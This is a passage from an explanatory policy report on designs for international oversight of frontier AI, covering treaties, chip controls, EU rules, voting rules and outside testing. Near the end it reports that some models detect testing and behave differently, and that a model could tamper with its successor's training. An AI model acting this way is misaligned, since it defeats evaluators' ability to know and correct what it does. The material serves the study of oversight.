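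Under this proposal, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries. In the strongest version, a country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Suppose country A lost its certificate and country B profited from selling it chips. Under ordinary sanctions, B would be tempted to keep selling and leave enforcement to others. Under the strongest version, B would lose its own certificate if it kept selling, and with it much of its trade with every other member. Members could avoid enforcing the rules only by agreeing together not to enforce them.

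National regulators would continue to deal with the companies, so a home state would not have to give international inspectors access to its developers' secrets, and its own regulator could respond quickly to a violation. For countries without such a regulator, the organisation could check companies directly as a service.

The import ban would be hard to apply to goods. A car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car, and much ordinary software now includes code written by AI. A ban on AI services would be easier to enforce, since customers usually know whose model they are paying for.

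The greater difficulty is the United States. If it failed certification, other members would have to stop using Claude, ChatGPT and perhaps the American cloud companies that host them, or break their own rule. Most governments would probably break the rule. Taiwan and South Korea could threaten to withhold chips and memory, but both rely on American military support. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding. That could work if the United States were in the group, or if strong developers were spread over many more countries than they are now.

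The proposal leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues define as AI built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes. They expected agreement on civilian AI to be easier and quicker to reach. But a government could exempt its best developer from the scheme by turning the company into a state project.

### What the EU can demand from foreign developers

The European Union binds foreign companies without a treaty by setting conditions for access to its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Foreign developers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

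These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself and require access to source code for that purpose. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

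Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by the spring of 2026, the maximum would be $900 million.

By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to show how firmly it will use them. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that cases may be slow. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later, which is long enough for a frontier model to fall well behind the best free models.

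Developers can also avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new Llama models that could work with images as well as text, because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. A model that a company sells only elsewhere, or keeps for its own research, may fall outside the Act. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

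The EU's power over a developer is narrower than that of the developer's home state. The EU could remove Fable 5 from the European market, but only the US government could make Anthropic switch it off for everyone. The US government can also oppose foreign rules on a developer's behalf. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American technology companies.

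An international body could strengthen this route by giving several large markets a common set of tests. A developer that can do without the European market might not be able to do without Japan, India and Brazil as well. Companies could also benefit, because one accepted evaluation would replace several national ones.

### Chips as the reward for joining

Belfield proposed to control access to chips instead of customers. The plan has four institutions, each of which would take years to develop:

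- National regulation would begin with a duty to tell the government about frontier training runs. Later, a developer would have to present evidence that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually it might need approval to start training and again to release the model.
- An International AI Agency would check that national rules met common safeguards. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Belfield expected it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes.
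- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that complied with those safeguards to import the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and auditors would make random checks on where it was.
- The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership to train frontier models in secure facilities. It would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining Western ones.

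Governments could also use chips to enforce rules on individual companies. A government could stop a developer that broke the rules from acquiring enough chips for another frontier training run. To find undeclared runs, it could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer might mean that the chip was busy with unreported work.

Belfield expected the cost of training models to keep the number of developers small. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which he thought possible by 2030, would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents. That is at least as many as manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

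The threat of being cut off from new chips is stronger when the industry is expanding quickly. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled every year, as it roughly did in 2025, a country that could get no new chips would see its share fall to a third of its original level after one year and a ninth after two, even if it kept all the chips it had.

Access to advanced chips is a weak incentive for the United States, however, because American companies design most of them. It would matter most to China, whose developers are short of chips. But the United States would have to offer advanced chips to its main rival in return for inspections, and its current export controls don't provide for such an exchange.

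Belfield's 2024 argument also relied partly on a US executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the testing framework his administration has since set up is voluntary.

The allied project could reach companies more directly than the other three institutions, since the companies would be partners in it. But it would also bring governments and the leading Western developers into one organisation, concentrating power as much as a single American project would. Belfield left agreements with adversaries for the last phase, by which time China would have spent years watching its rivals pool their resources and might trust them even less.

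### A treaty that limits training itself

The strictest design would stop the most powerful models from being trained at all. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of this design, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

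The parties would be states, led by the United States and China. Each would promise not to train models above certain limits and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from exceptions such as medical or self-driving systems |
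| More than 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

These limits are very low. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2023, would have been illegal. Even the much smaller INTELLECT-1 would have needed approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

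To enforce the limits, states would control where chips are kept. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find all such groups, register them and move them into such facilities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single unmonitored group could not easily break the ban.

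Better training methods would weaken that protection. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a group of chips a third as large could do the same work a year later. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), gives methods for training across many sites as an example of research an agreement might prohibit, but does not settle where the boundary should be.

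The draft depends on a degree of state control over compute that no government has shown. American officials can order a company to stop offering a model, but the draft would require them to make Amazon, Google and hundreds of smaller owners disclose their chips, move some of them and admit foreign inspectors, probably under a new law. China would have to register smuggled chips, whose owners have spent money and effort hiding them. The median estimate of these chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, 13 times the number in the earlier example of a ten-week frontier run. If governments missed a tenth of them, those 66,000 chips could finish the same run in under eight weeks.

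Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet want such an agreement. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

They want every country covered because a partial halt would only buy time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

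The penalties for a breach could therefore become severe. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but could go on to disrupt a project by other means. The draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company that hid one large training run could set off a security crisis between its home state and the rest of the world.

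### Promises from the companies themselves

Companies have made several sets of promises without a treaty. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below a limit they had set. The White House Accord and the Paris Declaration followed in 2026.

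These promises can take effect across borders faster than a treaty, but nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company has kept them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was meeting the commitments, and there was no court or inspector to settle the dispute.

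A company's promise carries more weight when a law backs it. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

An international body could also sign binding contracts with companies, as the World Health Organization does with makers of flu vaccines. Under a 2011 framework, companies that receive virus samples from its laboratory network agree to provide benefits in return, such as donating part of their vaccine production in a pandemic. The arrangement works because the companies want the samples. An AI oversight body would need to offer something developers want as much, perhaps an evaluation that many countries accept or early warning of attacks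 on their systems. A developer that didn't want the benefit could still decline to sign.

### What each route could do about published weights

If a developer planned to publish the weights of a model that could attack hospital networks, each of the five designs could help to stop the release beforehand. A national authority could require a licence, as Britain does for nerve agents, and a certification body could make that rule a condition of its certificate. The European Commission could demand safety measures before the model reached the EU, and Belfield's regulators could refuse to approve the release. Under the MIRI draft, a new model that needed more than 10²⁴ operations to train should not exist.

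Nuclear-style accounting does not work for model weights once they are public, because it relies on noticing that material such as plutonium is missing from a store, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A national ceiling of one tonne works for nerve agents, but no comparable limit could cover a file that thousands of people have at home.

Trade restrictions work little better, since a free download doesn't pass through customs. The AI Act does cover companies that publish models free of charge, but it requires less paperwork from them unless a model carries systemic risk. The Commission could press the developer and hosting sites to take the files down in Europe, though existing copies would remain.

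Controlling chips limits how many copies of a large model someone can run at once, but doesn't stop them from running it. A compressed GLM-5.2 needs at least six H100s, well under the MIRI draft's limit of 16. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open. Their draft would forbid large amounts of further training on such models, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the draft's lowest threshold.

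Penalties can still deter the next release. A company such as Z.ai needs more chips and customers for its next model, so the threat of losing either might persuade it to keep a dangerous model private. That threat would not deter someone who had stolen the weights and posted them anonymously.

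## Who would be members, and who would have the votes

Whatever legal route an oversight body used to reach developers, its members would have to vote on its rules, its budget and whether someone had broken an agreement. The founders of earlier technical agencies faced a similar problem, because a few states held most of the capability and many others wanted a say, since an accident or misuse could harm them too.

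### How older agencies give weight to capability

The IAEA's statute reserves seats on the agency's 35-member board for technically advanced states. Each year the outgoing board picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. The general conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22. Board members also have one vote each, and none has a veto. In June 2025 the board found, by 19 votes to three, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, although Russia and China voted against.

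The statute doesn't define "most advanced", so politics can influence who gets a seat. In 1977 the board gave Africa's seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the larger nuclear programme, because other members objected to apartheid.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) elects a council of 36 from three groups: states "of chief importance in air transport", states that contribute most to navigation facilities, and states chosen so that every major region has a seat. Because the other members vote, an important state can lose its seat, as Russia did in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine.

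The International Maritime Organization (IMO) reserves council seats for shipping's customers as well as its providers. Ten of the 40 seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping, and ten to other states with the largest interest in seaborne trade. The remaining 20 go to states with special maritime interests, spread across the regions.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives votes to private parties. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's conference. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against their own country's government. The ILO's governing body has 28 government seats, ten of them for states "of chief industrial importance", plus 14 for employers and 14 for workers.

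| Rule | Likely result if applied to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| IAEA board | The United States and China in the first ten, probably with Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands; seats for regions such as Africa and Latin America |
| ICAO council | Much the same leaders, if other states elected them; a second group of states that make chips or run strong testing institutes |
| IMO council | Ten seats for states that supply AI and ten for large customers, such as India, Brazil and Germany |
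| ILO conference | A quarter of the votes for developers and a quarter for another group, perhaps users or workers |

The IAEA rule would suit AI less well than it suits nuclear power, because the leading states are so far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so the other eight states in the top ten would share less than a fifth. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would probably get no seat because it isn't a UN member. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades without giving it a seat.

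States would also argue over how to measure capability, as they once did over how to measure shipping. In 1959 the members of the new maritime organisation had to elect a safety committee that included at least eight of the "largest ship-owning nations". They did not elect Liberia or Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the right measure and that the election had broken the organisation's convention.

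A rule based on where AI chips are located would favour the United Arab Emirates once its planned five-gigawatt campus opens, but one based on who uses them would credit much of that capacity to American companies.

A body could also give some states more votes than others, as the International Monetary Fund does. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes there, and major decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. If votes in an AI body were allocated in proportion to computing power, the United States would have 72 per cent and could pass nearly anything by itself.

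Basing votes on the square root of each state's share of compute would reduce that dominance. Suppose 18 other states had 1 per cent of the world's AI compute each. The United States would get √72, or about 8.5 votes, China √10, or about 3.2, and the others one each. That gives the United States 29 per cent of the votes, China 11 per cent and the rest 61 per cent. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the United States couldn't block one alone, and China and the other 18 could together outvote it. An American president would be unlikely to join on those terms.

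### What the September and Paris signatories promised

Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call of 21 September. The countries on the list published by Finland's president are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Both the president and the prime minister signed for Finland. None of the five developers with the most compute is based in any of these countries. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

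The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation. Governments would coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that "countries across all regions" had access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN members would explore an institution that could also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call doesn't specify those thresholds or who would sit on the institution's board.

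Access to expertise may matter most to signatories such as Kenya and Moldova, which have little prospect of building frontier models. Offering this access resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states that gave up weapons were promised help with civilian technology.

The Paris Call of 9 November brought in companies. According to the Canadian prime minister's office, as Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported, the first signatories were:

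- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri

Other counts give nine governments and nine companies, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser. There would be nine governments if Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, whose leaders also took part in the talks, had signed. The text is still open to new signatories.

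Five of the six states had already signed the September call, so France was the only new one. The companies were the larger gain, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Of the five developers with the most compute, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. By Epoch AI's median estimates, those two used about 48 per cent of the five developers' total compute at the end of 2025.

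The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color set out the commitments, drawing on a statement from the French presidency.

| Companies undertook to | Governments undertook to | Both undertook to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | Build a common framework for evaluating models |
| Let qualified independent experts evaluate them | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Put non-sensitive results in a public repository |
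| Have ways to interrupt a model and stronger internal oversight | | Share early warnings and reports of serious incidents |

The companies' promises are more specific than the governments'. An outsider could check whether OpenAI had published a model's known risks, but a government could "clarify" liability with either a strict new law or a consultation paper. No government promised to make independent testing compulsory, which most of the six had asked for in September. The French statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

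Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the contents but expected them to achieve nothing unless regulators followed up. That criticism applies to both texts, though the Paris Call's signatories at least include some of the people who could carry out its promises.

### What the main governments want, and why

The United States opposes giving an international body authority over AI. On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The same week, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift "toward global governance".

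Trump later gave a simpler reason, quoted in the Irish Times: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A country that expects to stay ahead sees inspection as giving away secrets for little in return. That reasoning would weaken if China caught up, or if American companies' agents caused an incident serious enough to make outside help valuable.

The administration has joined some discussions. The US treasury secretary took part in the Paris talks, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a hotline for warning each other of high-risk AI incidents. Washington calls the wider talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. A hotline doesn't require voting rules or expose model weights, which probably explains why both governments could accept it. However, it gives other countries no right to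 hear the warnings.

China didn't sign the September call either, but it supports oversight through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He objected to "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, referring to an American-led group on chip supply chains. Decisions by consensus would give China a say over any rule, and a UN forum would bring in many developing countries that want access to AI.

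China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 states signed its agreement, a much larger group than the Paris signatories, but states usually still have to ratify a treaty after signing it. The organization's promise of easier technology exports among members gives them a practical reason to do so.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, because the UN is the only top-level institution with universal membership. He compared it to the approach on climate change, where states agreed in 1992 on general aims and a regular conference, and left binding targets to later protocols such as Kyoto. A framework convention is easier to join because a state can sign without knowing exactly what it will have to do.

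After more than 30 years, the climate convention's parties still have not agreed on a voting rule for most decisions. They therefore work by consensus, which lets a few states hold up a text that nearly everyone else supports. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore wanted to "bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. A framework convention would be better suited to that aim than to responding to an emergency.

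Britain is working through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November of that year. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles:

- people stay in control of AI systems and can intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents
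- independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks
- the public benefits, for example through science and medicine

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that Britain's AI Security Institute was very uncertain but thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also said the world couldn't wait for the 2027 summit to act. The institute planned to publish draft technical standards before the G20 met in Miami.

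*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Britain was presenting itself as an honest broker. Britain has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This keeps Britain flexible in negotiations but gives it little to show other countries, because it would be asking them to require incident reports and independent checks before its own law did.

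Canada has moved between several forums. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed both calls and discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he told Xi how he thought a global framework could work. At a minimum, he wanted ways of monitoring AI and shared lessons from incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that he offered on 1 December to work with Britain through the G20.

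The name of Carney's board resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate regulators. Larger economies get up to three seats and smaller ones one or two, but the members decide by consensus and cannot impose rules. An AI version could begin quickly without a treaty, but it would depend on national AI regulators, which many countries don't yet have.

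### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN already has one AI body that gives no extra weight to countries with greater AI capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The limit stops American researchers from dominating the panel, but it also excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models.

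In September, Secretary-General António Guterres tried to fill that gap by inviting outside experts, including staff of frontier developers and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work, as El Balad reported. Their knowledge could improve the panel's assessments without giving companies control over the conclusions, provided the panel published who contributed and what they supplied.

The General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the panel, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. Governments and other participants discuss policy there but don't adopt binding rules. The UN can therefore collect evidence and hold a debate open to every state, but it would need a new mandate to enforce anything. The November committee vote on the UN's role in AI, 79 to 57, suggests that such a mandate would be contentious even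 among states without a leading developer.

### Whether companies should have seats

In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Ian Bremmer, who runs the political consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made the best-known case for including companies. They accepted that companies lack the legitimacy governments get from voters, but argued that private firms have so much control over AI that governments can't govern it without them. Suleyman was running an AI start-up at the time and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, so he had an interest in whether companies were included.

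Developers' technical knowledge is a strong argument for including them on the board. American officials needed Anthropic's help to analyse a jailbreak in June 2026, even though they have more technical staff than most governments. A board of only diplomats could easily set a test that developers knew was obsolete.

The argument from consent is that companies will comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Some companies already want common rules. OpenAI's leaders have asked for a global organisation that could slow development when necessary. According to Anews, Støre told Norwegian media that AI companies' concerns had prompted the September initiative.

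More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers also signed a 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They said the effort was needed because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

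The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI worried about excessive new controls. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred companies to design the mechanisms before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than panic. A single seat for "the industry" would hide these differences. The statement is also evidence that companies don't need seats, since its signatories asked a government to act.

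Burnham says AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Nobody elected Amodei or Sam Altman, and both have duties to investors that can conflict with the public's interest in a delay. In 2021, the political scientist Stephen Walt disputed Bremmer's wider claim about corporate power, arguing that technology firms have no territory or police force and remain subject to states that do. The June export order supports his argument for the United States, but much less for Norway or Kenya, which have no such power over Anthropic.

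Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, goes further, telling the news agency AWP that governments are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he thinks a global treaty would take years, and that large fines or prison terms for executives under existing law would work sooner. Such penalties could help with unlawful hacking by AI agents, but current law doesn't require most of the testing that the September signatories want.

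Capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, is already a problem in bodies that give companies no votes. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 per cent of the countries at an International Maritime Organization meeting on environmental rules had business representatives in their delegations. A government could likewise send company staff as its delegates to an AI board that excluded companies. Requiring delegates to disclose their employers would help more than excluding companies.

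Giving companies seats in an AI body would also favour today's leading developers. A developer with a vote could support a safety standard that it could easily afford to meet but that would ruin a new competitor. The list of member companies would soon be out of date, and it is unclear who could speak for both American and Chinese developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, mainly represents American developers.

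The ILO's voting rule limits companies' power to block governments and workers. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes and all the employers vote against, governments and workers still have 75 per cent. To defeat the text, the employers need more than another 8.3 per cent of the votes, which means persuading more than one government delegate in six if the workers stay united. The ILO also protects the balance within each delegation. If a country sends only one of its employers' and workers' delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote.

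An AI body could copy those numbers, but it would have trouble filling the other quarter. A frontier model might harm almost anyone, and the people at risk have no equivalent of trade unions, whose members choose their leaders. Civil society groups such as those that signed in Paris could speak for some of these people, though nobody elected the groups.

Two other arrangements give companies a smaller role. The International Telecommunication Union lets firms join and help to write technical standards, but only states vote on its treaties. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gives vaccine makers two of the 28 seats on its board and requires members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest. The telecommunications model is safer for AI oversight because developers could propose tests and explain why a threshold wouldn't work, but only states would vote on thresholds, budgets and breaches.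 Gavi's model would suit a body that bought or shared AI services, because it wouldn't be judging the firms on its board.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

States without a leading frontier developer have more influence over AI than their share of computing power suggests, because some control things that the leaders need. The Netherlands is the clearest example, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government effectively stopped ASML from shipping one of these machines to China.

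Using the same power against the United States would be much harder. ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, which gives Washington a way to retaliate. The Netherlands and South Korea are more likely to get results by offering delivery records in return for a seat than by threatening to stop deliveries.

Britain has an unusual form of influence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could require staff there to report risks, or protect those who speak out. But Google, its American owner, could respond by moving work to California, so this influence weakens the more often Britain uses it.

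Testing is probably the most useful thing middle powers can offer. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, and Singapore, Japan and Canada have their own institutes. Burnham has offered British expertise to other countries. After the Paris talks, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed exchanges on risk assessment but said states might monitor models in different ways.

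Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on this work in the autumn. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* describes plans for compatible security standards, regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, and possibly shared staff and coordinated evaluations. The two countries could share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Cooperation would help each country get more from its testers, although the testers would still need developers' permission to examine unreleased models.

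Pooling resources to build AI would be far more expensive. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and researchers at several European institutes proposed that countries develop advanced AI together by sharing infrastructure, data and talent (Paris Peace Forum, 2025). Their access to it would then depend less on the US government. SecurityWeek reported that the US order to Anthropic had fuelled distrust in Europe by the time G7 leaders met AI executives in June 2026.

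A joint project probably wouldn't reach the frontier soon. Even the EU's five planned gigafactories would together have only about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere this autumn, less than a thirtieth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. A joint project could still give its members a capable model and experienced staff, who would also make better inspectors.

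Carney has described the United States, China, France and Canada as at the forefront of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. This overstates the position of France and Canada as builders of models. They have a better claim to influence as organisers, because they can bring together governments and companies that wouldn't accept an invitation from Washington or Beijing.

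### A small club or every state

A small group of states can act faster and keep secrets better than a large one. Few states host leading developers or make essential chips, and they could warn each other about a dangerous model without telling 190 governments how to exploit it. The US-China hotline is the smallest possible version, covering the countries with most of the capability, but it has no independent member to say whether either is telling the truth.

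Universal membership has advantages that grow as models spread. If only some states joined, a developer barred from releasing a dangerous model in one country could move to a non-member state, and people everywhere can download published weights. States also have less reason to enforce rules they did not help make. However, Iceland and the United States would each have one vote in a universal body's general assembly, and the United States seems unlikely to accept orders from it about OpenAI.

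The G20 falls between the two. It includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, along with the European Union and African Union. But only five of the 20 countries that signed the September call are members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Finland and Norway, which started the initiative, would need an invitation.

The G20 has no treaty to protect its members' seats. In November 2025 Trump said he wouldn't invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami, although it was a full member and had just held the G20 presidency. Promises made at the G20 aren't legally binding, and one large state can block the final statement.

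In the long term, the IAEA's model would be better than a club alone. Every state could join, and a smaller board with seats for the leading states would make most decisions. An AI board would also need seats for large users of AI alongside its suppliers, as the IMO has for shipping's customers. A state under investigation should not vote on its own alleged breach, because its vote would reduce the number it needed from allies to protect itself.

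The United States would still have to want to join, and in 2026 it doesn't. Other willing governments could start with incident reports and shared testing, then admit more states as trust grew. They would have to settle the admission rule first. Seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s to coordinate export controls. It now has 48 members and admits new ones only by consensus. India applied in 2016 and is still outside, mainly because China objects.

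## Whether overseers can see what developers have

An oversight body can only judge what its inspectors see, regardless of who sits on its board. At present, inspectors would mostly see what developers chose to show them, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could limit what developers share.

### How outside testing works

Pre-deployment access means permission for an outside evaluator to test a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used it more than most evaluators. Its roughly 100 staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. AISI relies on voluntary agreements and can't compel a developer to hand over a model.

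Developers usually give testers a nearly finished model shortly before launch. The testers give it tasks, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, to learn what it could do for someone who got around them. They report their findings to the developer and publish some of them, often after launch.

AISI's latest test shows how hard it has become to measure the strongest models, because a test that a model passes at once can't show how much further its abilities go. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected to use it for several months more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through on the first attempt, in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier. But AISI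 called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the models could do more than it had measured, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI, which publishes research and works with Britain's security agencies, doesn't publish a full list of the models it has seen. In March 2026 ministers told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute tests or can access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). Other governments therefore can't assume that AISI has or hasn't checked a model.

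Testing a model just before release also isn't enough, for three reasons given in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models and responds to trouble, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Some models also detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently.

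### How Britain lost access and got it back

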